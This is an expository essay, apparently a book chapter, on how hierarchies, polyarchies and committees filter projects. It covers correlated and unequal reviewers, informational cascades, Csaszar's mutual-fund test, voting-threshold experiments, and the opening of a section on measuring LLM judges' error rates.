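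A simple rule comes closer. Reviewers keep examining a project until acceptances outnumber rejections by two, or the reverse. This is exactly Wald's test when a reviewer's two error rates are equal. It is nearly Wald's test in the running example, where it uses about 2% more reviews than the limit for the rule's own error rates. The table compares the rule with the four-person structures when half the projects are good.

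| Rule | Good / bad accepted | Average reviews | Profit with free reviews | Profit at 0.03 per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel chains, in turn | 87.0% / 17.2% | 2.47 | 0.349 | 0.275 |
| Successive pairs, in turn | 92.2% / 26.0% | 2.46 | 0.331 | 0.257 |
| Three of four, all at once | 81.9% / 8.4% | 4 | 0.368 | 0.248 |
| Three of four, in turn | 81.9% / 8.4% | 3.02 | 0.368 | 0.277 |
| Until one side leads by two | 94.1% / 15.5% | 3.19 | 0.393 | 0.297 |

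A modest review cost is enough to put both mixed structures ahead of a committee whose members all vote at once. If the members vote one at a time, the committee stays ahead of the parallel chains until a review costs about 0.033. The lead-by-two rule earns the most at that cost, but it has no fixed limit on the number of reviewers, and about 14% of projects need more than four.

The parallel chains fall short of the benchmark because they sometimes treat the same evidence differently. If the first reviewer rejects a project and both members of the other chain accept it, the company goes ahead. If the first reviewer accepts it, the second rejects it and the third accepts it, the company asks the fourth. In both cases, two reviewers have accepted the project, one has rejected it and one has not yet seen it. When each review costs 0.04, asking the last reviewer in both cases would raise profit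 from 0.251 to 0.256.

To do that, however, somebody would have to keep a record of the votes. In the parallel chains, each reviewer sends accepted projects to one place and rejected ones to another, and does not need to know the earlier verdicts. Even a majority vote among three reviewers working in turn requires more information. A project that the second reviewer accepts goes ahead if the first also accepted it, but goes to the third if the first rejected it. Someone therefore has to pass the count along with the project or send it to a chairperson.

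*How Decisions Can Be Organized* lists changes that managers can evaluate with this kind of model, such as adding an employee, paying for more skill, and adding or removing a channel of communication. In the example above, keeping a record of the votes is worth about 0.005 per project, before subtracting the cost of keeping it. A mixed structure can therefore be sensible if counting votes is difficult or slow, but the case for it is weak if everyone's votes can be recorded on a shared form at almost no cost.

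### When the portfolio changes

Sah and Stiglitz suggested that robustness might answer their puzzle. A complex structure might do better than a simple structure on one portfolio but worse on another that the organization also expects to face. They left this for future research.

With four identical reviewers, the example supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose half the projects are good in some years and 80% are good in others, but the organization cannot change its structure. The last column assumes reviews are free and shows the most by which each structure falls short of the better committee in either kind of year.

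| Structure | Profit if 50% are good | Profit if 80% are good | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four | 0.368 | 0.639 | 0.070 |
| Two of four | 0.312 | 0.709 | 0.056 |
| Parallel chains | 0.349 | 0.662 | 0.047 |
| Successive pairs | 0.331 | 0.685 | 0.037 |

The mixed structures are never the best or the worst here. They are a hedge because they accept some of the projects that two reviewers accept, which are worth taking in good years but not in ordinary ones.

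This hedge has no value to an organization that cares only about average profit. A fixed structure's profit is a weighted sum of its two acceptance probabilities, so its average profit over several portfolios equals its profit on the average portfolio, and some committee always does at least as well on that portfolio. If the two kinds of year are equally common, a committee that requires two acceptances out of four earns 0.510 on average, slightly more than the 0.508 of the successive pairs. An organization that can tell which kind of year it is in would earn more, 0.538, by keeping the committee and changing the number of acceptances it requires.

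## What if reviewers make the same mistakes, differ in skill or see earlier verdicts?

The proof that a simple committee does at least as well as any other structure, before review costs, depends on members being equally able and making their mistakes independently. Real reviewers often differ in skill and make related mistakes. Two loan officers who trust the same credit report may approve the same bad loan, and an officer who sees a colleague's approval in the file may review the loan less carefully. Such problems affect how much another reviewer helps, and sometimes which structure is best.

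### Correlated verdicts

A secret vote keeps reviewers from copying one another, but it doesn't make their mistakes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists influences that can push several votes the same way, including shared evidence, a shared method and heat or noise in the room. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors, and often expert panels, respond to a common body of evidence rather than directly to the truth. Evidence that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others.

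Let ρ be the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts on projects of the same type. It is 0 if they judge independently and 1 if they always agree. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives a general formula for two correlated votes. For two equally able reviewers, it makes the probability that both accept

p² + ρp(1 − p),

which is the acceptance probability of a hierarchy. Both reject with probability (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p), and a polyarchy accepts everything else. The gap between the two structures is therefore

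2(1 − ρ)p(1 − p).

The acceptance rates below are for the running example, in which each reviewer accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

| Correlation (ρ) | Two in series: good / bad | Two in parallel: good / bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% / 9% | 96% / 51% |
| 0.25 | 68% / 14.3% | 92% / 45.8% |
| 0.5 | 72% / 19.5% | 88% / 40.5% |
| 1 | 80% / 30% | 80% / 30% |

As ρ approaches 1, both structures behave like a single reviewer, so the choice between them stops mattering. If ρ is the same for good and bad projects, the better structure stays better, but its advantage shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ. At β = 1, adding a second reviewer in series raises profit per project by 0.025 if the two are independent and by 0.0125 if ρ is 0.5.

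The better structure can change if reviewers share one kind of mistake more than the other. Suppose the same frauds tend to fool both reviewers, so ρ is 0.5 for bad projects, while their verdicts on good projects are independent. At β = 1, the hierarchy was ahead when all mistakes were independent, but now it earns 0.223 and the polyarchy earns 0.278. Requiring a second approval still rejects as many good projects as before, but it stops fewer bad ones.

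Correlation can also be negative, for instance if one reviewer looks for legal faults and the other for technical ones. At ρ = −0.25, the hierarchy accepts 60% of good projects and under 4% of bad ones, and earns 0.281 instead of 0.275.

### A verdict that everyone shares

With three or more reviewers, the correlation between each pair doesn't determine how often all of them agree. As Kaniovski points out, many joint distributions fit the same individual probabilities and pairwise correlations. To work out how often all the reviewers agree, we also need to know where the correlation comes from.

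Suppose that three reviewers give one shared verdict on 30% of projects, perhaps because they all rely on the same report, and judge independently on the rest. The shared verdict is as accurate as one reviewer's. Unanimity then accepts a bad project with probability

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.109,

or 10.9%, compared with 2.7% for independent reviewers. The correlation between any two reviewers in this case is 0.3. Other patterns with the same pairwise correlation would let unanimity accept anything from 0.6% to 15.3% of bad projects.

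| Acceptances required | Independent: good / bad accepted | Profit at β = 1 | 30% shared: good / bad accepted | Profit at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.2% / 2.7% | 0.243 | 59.8% / 10.9% | 0.245 |
| Two of three | 89.6% / 21.6% | 0.340 | 86.7% / 24.1% | 0.313 |
| One of three | 99.2% / 65.7% | 0.168 | 93.4% / 55.0% | 0.192 |

Each profit in the last column lies 30% of the way from the independent committee's profit to the 0.250 that one reviewer earns alone. The shared verdict therefore lowers profit under the majority rule, which earns more than a single reviewer, and slightly raises it under the other two rules, which earn less.

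Adding reviewers can't remove the shared mistakes. However many reviewers must agree, they will all accept 30% of the bad projects on which they share a verdict, which is 9% of all bad projects. Requiring ten reviewers to agree instead of three reduces false acceptances only from 10.9% to 9.0%, while the share of good projects accepted falls from 59.8% to 31.5%. A very large committee with a well-chosen k would still accept 9% of bad projects and reject 6% of good ones. It would earn 0.425 before review costs, less than the 0.443 that eight independent reviewers earn.

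Unanimous approval also becomes weaker evidence. Three independent acceptances are about 19 times as likely for a good project as for a bad one. With the shared verdict, the ratio is only 5.5 for three reviewers and 3.5 for ten. Ten people judging independently would seldom all accept even a good project, so when all ten do accept, they most likely relied on the same thing.

This can make a dissenting vote count in a project's favor. If only 10% of projects are good and five reviewers examine each one, a project that all five accept is good 36% of the time, while one that exactly four accept is good 62% of the time. If gains and losses are equal, the organization should accept the second project and reject the first. A rule that rejects a project for having too many acceptances is called non-monotonic. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, notes that Shapley and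 Grofman showed in 1984 that such a rule can be more reliable than majority vote for some patterns of correlation.

The example is extreme because a shared verdict applies to every reviewer, so a single dissent proves that they judged independently. In an older model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, each person copies an opinion leader only with some probability. Some reviewers could then dissent even when others had copied the leader's mistake, so four votes out of five would be less reassuring.

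### What remains of the jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem, by which a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, assumes that voters' opinions are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, replaced this with a weaker assumption, that opinions are independent once we fix both the truth and all the causes the voters share. Some problems are then easy, and each voter is right with a probability p above one half. Others are hard because the shared evidence is misleading, as when a pregnancy test gives a team of doctors a false negative, and each voter is right with probability 1 − p.

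As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the share of problems that are easy. For example, if 80% of problems are easy and p is 0.8, one person is right 68% of the time and a majority of three is right 74% of the time, but no group gets above 80%.

In this theorem, a larger group is still better as long as most problems are easy, but this result depends on voters being exactly as bad at hard problems as they are good at easy ones. Suppose instead that they are right 90% of the time on easy problems and 40% on hard ones, and that 60% of problems are easy. One person is then right 70% of the time and a majority of three 72%, but a very large group is right only 60% of the time, because it gets every hard problem wrong.

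Ladha showed in 1992 that majorities still become almost always right if the average correlation between voters is low enough. Berg and Ladha also studied models in which opinions spread from voter to voter. In one, a group was more reliable than an individual but never became infallible. Pivato proved more generally that, under many voting rules, a large group converges on the right answer if the average covariance between its members becomes small as the group grows. This can happen when people influence one another through a sparse social network, or when they deliberate and nobody has too much influence.

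In the example with the shared verdict, each new reviewer is as correlated with the existing ones as they are with one another, so the average correlation never falls. If reviewers shared mistakes only with colleagues in their own office, adding offices would lower the average and the errors would keep shrinking. Additional reviewers therefore help most when they use sources that the existing reviewers don't.

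Kaniovski found that enlarging a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate beyond it. But the theorem assumes that pairwise correlations describe all the dependence between votes, so the correlation ρ can be at most 2/(n − 1) in a jury of n. A correlation of 0.3 is then impossible with more than seven members, so the improvement at large sizes applies only to weakly correlated juries.

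Voting in groups can also help when reviewers' verdicts are correlated. Suppose nine reviewers work in offices of five, two and two, and colleagues in the same office always agree. In a direct majority vote, the office of five always decides the outcome, so the nine reviewers perform the same as one. If each office has one vote instead, the outcome is the majority of three independent verdicts, and profit at β = 1 rises from 0.250 to 0.340. According to Pivato, Owen made the general argument for such indirect voting in 1986.

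### Reviewers of unequal skill

If some reviewers are better than others, counting votes wastes information. Suppose that reviewer i is right with probability pᵢ, whether a project is good or bad. An acceptance from this reviewer multiplies the odds that the project is good by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a rejection divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should count with weight

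wᵢ = log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)].

*Ranking of weighted majority rules* credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving that this weighted majority is optimal. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman derived the same weights for independent votes when both alternatives are equally likely to be right and the two kinds of error are equally serious.

These weights can be very unequal. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The first should outweigh five dissenters of the second kind but not six. Under certain assumptions about how skill varies in a panel, *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) finds that following the best expert is far more likely to be optimal than following a simple majority, especially in large panels. That doesn't mean either rule is usually best, since there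 are many weighted rules in between.

When reviewers are better at judging one type of project than the other, acceptances and rejections need separate weights. In the running example, an acceptance adds 0.98 to the logarithm of the odds and a rejection subtracts 1.25. Suppose two of these reviewers work with an expert who accepts 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, and whose vote adds or subtracts 2.20. At β = 1, two rejections outweigh the expert's acceptance, but two acceptances don't outweigh the expert's rejection. The best rule therefore requires approval from the expert and at least one other reviewer.

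This rule is a mixed architecture that puts the expert in series with a parallel pair. It earns 0.407 per project before review costs, compared with 0.400 for the expert alone and 0.398 for a simple majority of the three. Adding two ordinary reviewers to an expert can therefore make decisions worse if every vote counts equally. The expert's position also matters, since the same structure earns only 0.337 if the expert trades places with one of the others.

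Using such weights requires knowing how good each reviewer is. Gupta found that designing a good hierarchy also requires this knowledge, and suggested that an organization without it use a committee instead if its members are patient.

### The order of reviewers

In a hierarchy with fixed error rates, the order of the reviewers doesn't affect which projects are accepted. The expert and one ordinary reviewer in series accept 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of good projects and 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of bad ones, whoever goes first. But the order does affect the cost of reviewing, because the second reviewer evaluates only the projects the first accepts.

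Suppose that an expert review costs 0.03, an ordinary one costs 0.01, and half the projects are good. With the two reviewers in series, the ordinary reviewer accepts 55% of projects, so putting the ordinary reviewer first costs 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.03 = 0.0265 per project. The expert accepts 50%, so putting the expert first costs 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.035. The reviewer with the lower cost per rejection should go first when two reviewers work in series, and the one with the lower cost per acceptance should go first in a polyarchy.

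The order in which reviewers give their verdicts can affect decisions if they adjust their standards or want different things. In Gupta's committee model, a biased member gains an advantage by speaking first.

### When managers choose their successors

Reviewers' skill depends partly on who hires them. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, studied organizations where a boss appoints both the next boss and all the subordinates. They call these organizations hierarchies, in the ordinary sense of a group with someone in charge. A good manager picks a good person for a post with probability q1, and a bad manager does so with a lower probability, q2. An economy is more centralized if more of its managers work in large organizations.

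In the long run, the share of good managers averages

q2 / (1 − q1 + q2),

whatever the degree of centralization. But the number of good managers varies more over time in a centralized economy, because one person's ability to choose affects many posts at once.

Suppose that good managers choose good successors 80% of the time (q1 = 0.8) and bad managers do so 30% of the time (q2 = 0.3), so that 60% of managers are good on average. If two managers each choose their own successor, both posts have good managers 36% of the time and bad ones 16% of the time. If one of them fills both posts, these figures rise to 42% and 22%. With ten posts, all the managers are bad about 1.1% of the time if one boss appoints everyone, and about 0.01% if each manager appoints a successor. A shared boss influences the quality of all the managers, just as a misleading report can lead several reviewers to make the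 same mistake.

Through this variation, centralization lowers expected output if each additional good manager adds less than the one before, and raises it if each adds more. Risk aversion counts against centralization in either case. Sah and Stiglitz also consider managers who select both projects and successors, with two approvals needed in the centralized economy and one in the decentralized economy. If good and bad managers accept the same fraction of projects, the decentralized economy earns more when that fraction is below one half, which again favours a polyarchy when reviewers are strict.

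Sah extended the idea to governments. Many developing countries centralized political authority after the Second World War. A few, such as South Korea and Singapore, did very well, but most did poorly. Sah considered this pattern consistent with the theory, and warned against citing the successes alone as evidence for centralized rule. In the model, centralization makes results vary more but leaves average quality unchanged, so it can explain why the results differed so much but not why most were poor. Sah also argued that one very bad ruler can do damage that lasts for many later periods.

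### Informational cascades

So far, other reviewers' votes on a project have not influenced a reviewer's own verdict. In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models in which people decide in turn and see what their predecessors chose, but not why. It can then be rational for people to ignore their own information and follow the others. An informational cascade occurs when everyone from some point on does this.

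Suppose that the reviewers in the running example vote aloud, one after another, and that each wants to cast the right vote. Half of the projects are good, and gains equal losses. The first reviewer gets a bad impression and rejects the project. The second has a good impression, but must weigh it against the rejection. Together they give odds of

0.29 × 2.67 ≈ 0.76,

or a 43% chance that the project is good, so she rejects it too. The third reviewer can work out that the second would have rejected the project whatever her impression, so her vote carries no information. He is in the same position as she was, and also rejects. One person's bad impression has settled the matter, however many reviewers follow.

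A cascade of acceptances takes a little longer to start. After one acceptance, the second reviewer still follows her own impression. If she accepts too, the odds are about 7 to 1 that the project is good, so the next reviewer should accept even if her own impression is bad.

With three members and majority rule, open voting in turn accepts 76.8% of good projects and 15.3% of bad ones. It earns 0.308, compared with 0.340 for a secret vote. The difference grows as members are added. Open voting levels off at accepting about 76% of good projects and about 11% of bad ones, whereas a large committee voting secretly makes almost no mistakes.

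Each of these reviewers wants her own vote to be right, perhaps because the organization records the votes. If the second reviewer cared only about the committee's decision, she would do better to accept after the first rejection. The third reviewer could then decide, and two good impressions out of three are enough to justify acceptance. So rewarding people for the accuracy of their own votes can make a committee less accurate.

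Cascades can also start in a hierarchy, where the upper levels always know that the lower ones accepted. In the example, a second reviewer with a bad impression should still reject, but a third reviewer with a bad impression should accept, for the same reason as the last member of a unanimous committee. Three levels therefore make the same decisions as two. This yields a higher profit at β = 1 than three levels that ignore one another, but if an organization added the third level to reduce false acceptances from 9% to 2.7%, the rate would stay at 9%.

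### Passing on more than a verdict

A cascade loses the private information of the people who follow it. In the committee of three, this is easy to fix because each reviewer has only a good or a bad impression. If reviewers report their impressions as well as their votes, or write down a verdict before seeing anyone else's, the committee can count all three impressions and earn 0.340 again.

When impressions come in degrees, reviewers earn more by sharing scores than by sharing verdicts, even without a cascade. In the earlier case of normally distributed noise, half of the projects gain z and the rest lose z. One reviewer earns 0.341z per project. Two reviewers who share only verdicts earn at most 0.388z, but they earn 0.421z if they average their estimates and accept a project when the average is positive.

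Averaging works this well only if the estimates have independent errors. Two high scores based on the same faulty forecast are no more informative than one, and the scores alone don't reveal the common source, though the reviewers' reasons can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as the sharing of sources, which gives each person a wider basis for judgment but makes people's judgments more alike. Group members who already rely on the same sources gain little from deliberation beyond discovering that they do.

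That discovery can be valuable, for example when the three reviewers who share a verdict on 30% of projects judge a pool in which only 10% are good. If the organization sees only their votes, even a unanimously approved project is more likely to be bad than good, so the organization should reject everything and earn nothing. If the reviewers also say what they relied on, the organization can accept the projects that all three approved on separate grounds. It then earns 0.019 per project before review costs, compared with 0.027 if the reviewers had always judged independently.

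## Do real organizations show the predicted errors?

A test of Sah and Stiglitz's model requires counts of both the bad projects an organization accepted and the good ones it rejected. A bank can count the approved loans that went bad, but it usually can't count the good loans it turned down, because nobody finds out whether those borrowers would have repaid.

Suppose two reviewers from the running example, who each accept 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, screen 100 projects of each type. In series, they accept 9 bad projects and reject 36 good ones. In parallel, they accept 51 bad projects and reject 4 good ones. Someone who sees only the failures among accepted projects would count 9 mistakes in series and 51 in parallel, but the totals are 45 and 55 once rejected good projects are included.

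Some rejected projects do leave a record. The venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners publishes an "anti-portfolio" of investments it regrets passing up. But a firm chooses what goes on such a list, and the list can't include companies that failed only because nobody funded them. Researchers also need to know how an organization makes its decisions, which an organization chart rarely shows.

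### A test on 609 mutual funds

Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, got around these problems by studying mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy stocks and other assets. American funds have to report their holdings every quarter, so a researcher can see which stocks a fund bought and which it didn't, then use market prices to compare how they did. The study, which Csaszar describes as the first large-sample test of the model, covers 153,457 purchases by 609 funds between late 2004 and early 2007.

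Csaszar used descriptions of how funds are run, published by the investment research firm Morningstar, to sort the funds into three groups. In 324 funds, one manager made the decisions. In 52 "decentralized" funds, which correspond to a polyarchy, several managers each bought stocks independently. For example, three firms each picked ten stocks for one fund. In 233 "centralized" funds, the managers decided together, which corresponds to a committee that requires unanimity.

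The coding of the centralized group is the least certain. If a description named several managers but didn't say how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they all had to agree. He argued that this is the usual arrangement, and that managers who work separately want separate credit. He and a research assistant agreed on 96% of the funds, but this shows only that they applied the rules consistently. If some of these funds let managers buy independently, the error probably made the two groups look more alike than they were.

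Csaszar dropped the few funds with intermediate voting thresholds, so the study can't test majority rule. The descriptions of the funds' structure also date from December 2007, after the purchases. This is a minor problem because funds rarely change structure. Only four of 500 funds that Morningstar tracked in 2007 did.

### How Csaszar measured the errors

For each fund and quarter, Csaszar listed the stocks the fund might have bought, meaning those it had reported holding in any of the last seven quarters, including the current one. He called a stock good if its return in the next quarter was at least the average for the list, and bad otherwise. He measured false acceptances by adding up the losses on the bad stocks a fund bought, and false rejections by adding up the gains on the good stocks it didn't buy.

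In his example, a fund chooses three stocks from a list of six whose returns turn out to be −5%, −2%, −1%, 1%, 3% and 4%. It buys the ones that return −2%, −1% and 4%. Its losses on bad stocks add up to 3 percentage points, and the gains it missed add up to 4. Across all 20 ways of choosing three of these stocks, both figures average 4, so this fund does better than chance at avoiding losses and no better than chance at catching gains.

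The average fund bought 16 stocks from a list of 195, which allows far too many possible portfolios to check them all. Csaszar therefore used bootstrapping, in which a computer drew 100,000 random portfolios of the same size from the same list. A fund's error score is the number of standard deviations by which its error exceeds their average error. This makes funds comparable even if one had a much worse set of stocks to choose from.

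The lists leave out any stock that managers considered but never bought. Such a stock is the closest equivalent to photocopying, which most office-equipment companies turned down for good. Csaszar kept the lists narrow to avoid unfairly blaming a utilities fund for ignoring technology companies. He got similar results with broader lists of all the stocks held by funds in the same investment category.

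### The size of the differences

The last column compares decentralized with centralized funds after controlling for market risk, the size of the fund and its parent company, and the type of investment. The 95% intervals use the standard errors from Csaszar's regressions.

| Measure | Centralized | One manager | Decentralized | Difference with controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks bought per quarter | 15.9 | 15.3 | 26.1 | 72% more (25% to 137%) |
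| False rejection score | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.28 | −0.16 (−0.31 to −0.01) |
| False acceptance score | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.15 (0.00 to 0.29) |

All three differences are in the predicted direction. Decentralized funds bought more stocks, missed less of the available gains and took larger losses on bad stocks. (Csaszar puts the increase in purchases at 30% to 50%, which is less than his coefficients imply if he used natural logarithms.) Funds with one manager had error scores between those of the other groups, but their scores weren't reliably different from those of centralized funds.

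The evidence for more purchases is strong, but both intervals for the error scores come very close to zero. The regressions use 6,090 observations, one for each fund in each quarter, but the comparison depends on only 52 decentralized funds. Structure alone explains less than 1% of the variation in either error score. Csaszar expected a small effect because stock returns are hard to predict, and argued that structure may matter more where good judgment affects results more.

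### Another explanation for the error scores

The error scores support the model less than they seem to. In the model, a polyarchy makes fewer false rejections and more false acceptances because it accepts more projects. But Csaszar compared each fund with random portfolios of the same number of stocks, which removes the effect of buying more stocks.

When a fund buys a fixed number of stocks, the counts of false acceptances and false rejections rise and fall together, because replacing a bad stock with a good one reduces both by one. The scores can move in opposite directions only because they also depend on the size of gains and losses.

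Suppose two funds each buy two of the same six stocks. One buys the stocks that return −2% and 1%, and the other buys those that return −5% and 4%. Both funds pick one bad stock, miss two good ones and have returns that add up to −1%. But the first has losses of 2% and missed gains of 7%, while the second has losses of 5% and missed gains of 4%. The second fund looks like a polyarchy because it bought stocks with larger price swings.

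Csaszar's decentralized funds therefore seem to have bought more volatile stocks than the centralized ones, relative to the stocks on their lists. Their structure may be the reason. A stock that one manager loves and another distrusts is probably riskier than one they both like, and only a decentralized fund would buy it. But companies that want bolder funds may also choose to divide the money among independent managers. The controls for risk don't settle this, because they measure how a whole fund moves with the market, not how volatile its individual purchases are.

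Csaszar considered whether funds with different structures might differ in other ways. He argued that managers want to beat a benchmark and have no reason to prefer one kind of error. He also found that structure had no significant effect on errors in selling. Fund managers told him they think carefully about what to buy but often sell semi-automatically, for example when a price falls below a preset level. This fits the idea that structure affects decisions people discuss. But a preference for volatile stocks could also explain the pattern, since it would mainly affect what a fund buys.

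The number of purchases is better evidence for the model, because it doesn't depend on the error scores. If returns are nearly unpredictable, a fund that buys more of the stocks on its list will also buy more bad ones and miss fewer good ones. But a company might hire several independent managers because it wants a fund with many stocks. In one of Csaszar's examples, five outside advisers each chose eight to 15 stocks. Comparing the same fund before and after a change in structure would help separate these explanations, but too few funds changed structure.

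### Did either structure earn more?

The mutual fund data provide no evidence that one structure is more profitable than another. The two error scores add up to 0.00 for decentralized funds and −0.02 for each of the other groups, and none of these totals differs reliably from zero. Each group therefore did about as well as it would have by picking stocks at random from its list.

Csaszar estimates that reducing one error score by 0.15 would raise an annual return of 10% to about 11.3% if nothing else changed. But in decentralized funds, larger losses offset the gains from missing fewer good stocks. Csaszar suggests this is why most funds have a single manager, the cheapest structure.

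Csaszar recommends parallel decisions for organizations that lose more from missed opportunities, such as a well-funded research laboratory in a race to be first, and unanimity for those that lose more from bad projects. This advice follows from the model, but it can't be tested on mutual funds, because missing a one-dollar gain costs a fund as much as losing a dollar. He proposed studying industries where the two errors have different costs, to see whether firms with the better-suited structure perform better or survive longer.

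Another study of mutual funds did find a difference in returns. Xia (2022), in *Essays on Mutual Fund Performance and Predictability*, reports joint work with Saurin Patel and Sergei Sarkissian that compared team-managed American stock funds with a lead manager ("vertical" teams) to those without one ("horizontal" teams). After adjustment for five common sources of risk, funds with lead managers earned 0.75 percentage points less per year. They also had less concentrated portfolios and less of the risk that comes from choosing particular stocks, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weaker stock selection.

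This result concerns authority within a team, so it doesn't show that a polyarchy, in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, earns more than a hierarchy. A lead manager may be able to decide alone, while a horizontal team may require everyone to agree, in which case Csaszar would have put it in his centralized group. Companies may also appoint lead managers to different kinds of funds or teams than the ones they organize horizontally.

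### People vote differently when the threshold changes

Draper Fisher Jurvetson, a venture capital firm, found that promising startups often failed to get enough votes from its investment committee. It changed the rule so that one yes vote was enough, but members then became much less willing to vote yes, and the change didn't have the effect the firm wanted. *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* (Piezunka and Schilke, 2023) uses this case to introduce ten experiments on whether people adjust their votes to the number of yes votes required.

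Participants acted as partners in a venture capital firm and voted on nine startups based on real companies, four of which had grown and five of which had failed. In the first experiment, 140 business students worked in teams of three to five. A team gained two points for investing in a successful startup and lost one for investing in a failure. Students voted for an average of 2.86 startups when one yes vote was enough for the team to invest, and 3.89 when the team needed two.

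The second experiment, with 351 participants in an online seminar, extended the result to a threshold of three. The average number of yes votes rose from 3.74 at a threshold of one to 4.22 at two and 4.65 at three. Veto rules had a similar effect. Participants approved 5.26 startups on average when a single no vote could block an investment, and 4.66 when blocking it took three.

These adjustments match Sah and Stiglitz's second model, in which reviewers become stricter when their own acceptance is more likely to be decisive. In another experiment, teams needed only one yes vote to accept a startup, and some participants first had to imagine that theirs was the only yes vote. They voted for 3.45 startups on average, compared with 3.84 for those who wrote about something unrelated. The number of yes votes required had a weaker effect when teams talked before voting, and no clear effect when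 participants believed they knew more about a startup than their teammates did.

A rough calculation suggests that such adjustments can cancel about 60% of the effect of requiring a second vote. Suppose that five people vote independently and that all the startups are equally attractive. At the voting rates from the first experiment, a team would invest in 85% of startups under the one-vote rule. If nobody voted differently, requiring two votes would reduce this to 51%. Because people vote more generously under the stricter rule, the figure is 72%.

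Piezunka and Schilke also compared the decisions of about 50 teams from two of the experiments and found no significant difference in the number of investments under the two rules (p = 0.09). They conclude that changes in voting can substantially offset a change in the threshold. But with so few teams, the number of investments could still differ moderately between the rules, so the result doesn't contradict Csaszar's finding that decentralized funds buy more.

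These experiments counted yes votes, which can't show whether people became stricter or better at telling good startups from bad ones. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2021) distinguish these possibilities in *Context and Aggregation*, a laboratory experiment on centralized and decentralized structures. They examine whether people's positions, their incentives and the structure change how strict they are or how well they discriminate. The distinction matters for profit because a reviewer who only becomes stricter accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones, while one who discriminates better can reduce both errors.

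### Learning from projects that nobody pursued

False rejections are hidden from reviewers as well as researchers. A reviewer who never learns which rejected projects were good has little chance to correct a standard that is too strict.

*Learning from Omission Errors*, an unpublished manuscript, tests this with an online experiment in which 123 participants decided whether to launch each of 20 cars. A car's profit, from −9 to 9 points, depended on its engine, transmission and body style, and participants had to work out which features were valuable. Everyone saw the results of the cars they launched. Some also saw how the cars they rejected would have done, and others saw a competitor's cars and results.

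Among participants who saw only the results of their own launches, each false acceptance in the last four rounds was associated with 43% higher odds of making the right decision in the next round. False rejections had no such effect. Among those who also saw the results of rejected cars, each recent false rejection was associated with 39% higher odds of a right decision, but false acceptances had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that learning from one kind of mistake may crowd out learning from the other.

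The evidence for this is mixed. In a simpler version of the task with only two features, participants in every group seemed to learn from false acceptances but not from false rejections, even when they saw the results of rejected cars. The statistical method may also exaggerate learning. It compares decisions within each person's 20 rounds, and with only 20 rounds, someone who has just made several mistakes has fewer left to make in the others. For a person who gets 14 of the 20 decisions right, this alone can raise the odds of a right decision by about a third for each recent mistake. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the percentages.

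Seeing a competitor's results helped some participants more than others. Participants who were ahead of the competitor seemed to learn from their false rejections, while those behind learned mainly from their false acceptances. If companies behave the same way, those falling behind may be the least likely to notice the opportunities they missed.

Piezunka, Aggarwal and Posen (2022), in *The Aggregation–Learning Trade-off*, argue that a decision structure combines people's knowledge and also affects what they learn. In their simulation, the structure helps determine what feedback people receive.

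The running example shows how a trade-off can arise. Suppose every reviewer votes on every project and later sees the results of accepted projects only. The table shows how often a reviewer who made a mistake would find out.

| Rule | Good projects the reviewer rejected: result seen | Bad projects the reviewer accepted: result seen |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, both must accept | 0% | 30% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 64% | 51% |
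| Two reviewers, one acceptance is enough | 80% | 100% |

If both reviewers must accept a project, a reviewer never learns that a project they rejected was good, because it doesn't go ahead. If one acceptance is enough, they usually do learn this, because the other reviewer accepted it. Requiring only one acceptance could therefore earn more in the long run, even if it earns less today, if the extra feedback makes reviewers better.

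People may not make equal use of the feedback they get, however. In *Decision Centralization and Learning from Experience in Groups*, Park, Gonzalez and Puranam used an experiment and computer models to compare individuals with centralized and decentralized groups. Centralized groups changed their views and explored new options the most, followed by individuals and then decentralized groups. Participants who became leaders of centralized groups actively looked for new information. Giving one person responsibility for a decision may therefore encourage learning in a way the table leaves out.

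An organization can also get feedback on its rejections without changing its voting rule if it carries out a few rejected projects chosen at random. In the running example, with 100 good and 100 bad projects and gains and losses of 1, switching from two reviewers in series to two in parallel to get more feedback would cost 10. Keeping the series and carrying out a random 5% of the rejected projects would cost about 2.75 on average. This sample would reveal only about one in 20 of the false rejections, but because it is random, the organization could use it to estimate how many good projects it turns down.

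## How well do AI reviewers fit the model's assumptions?

Developers increasingly use one large language model, often called an "LLM judge", to check the work of another. The judge reads a program, a proof or an answer and returns a verdict. Its error rates are easier to measure than those of a bank or a mutual fund, because researchers can give it work they know to be good or bad and count both kinds of mistake. They can also test whether several judges err independently, as Sah and Stiglitz assumed.

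### Error rates for code and proofs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether programs met their written requirements. The programs came from more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program.

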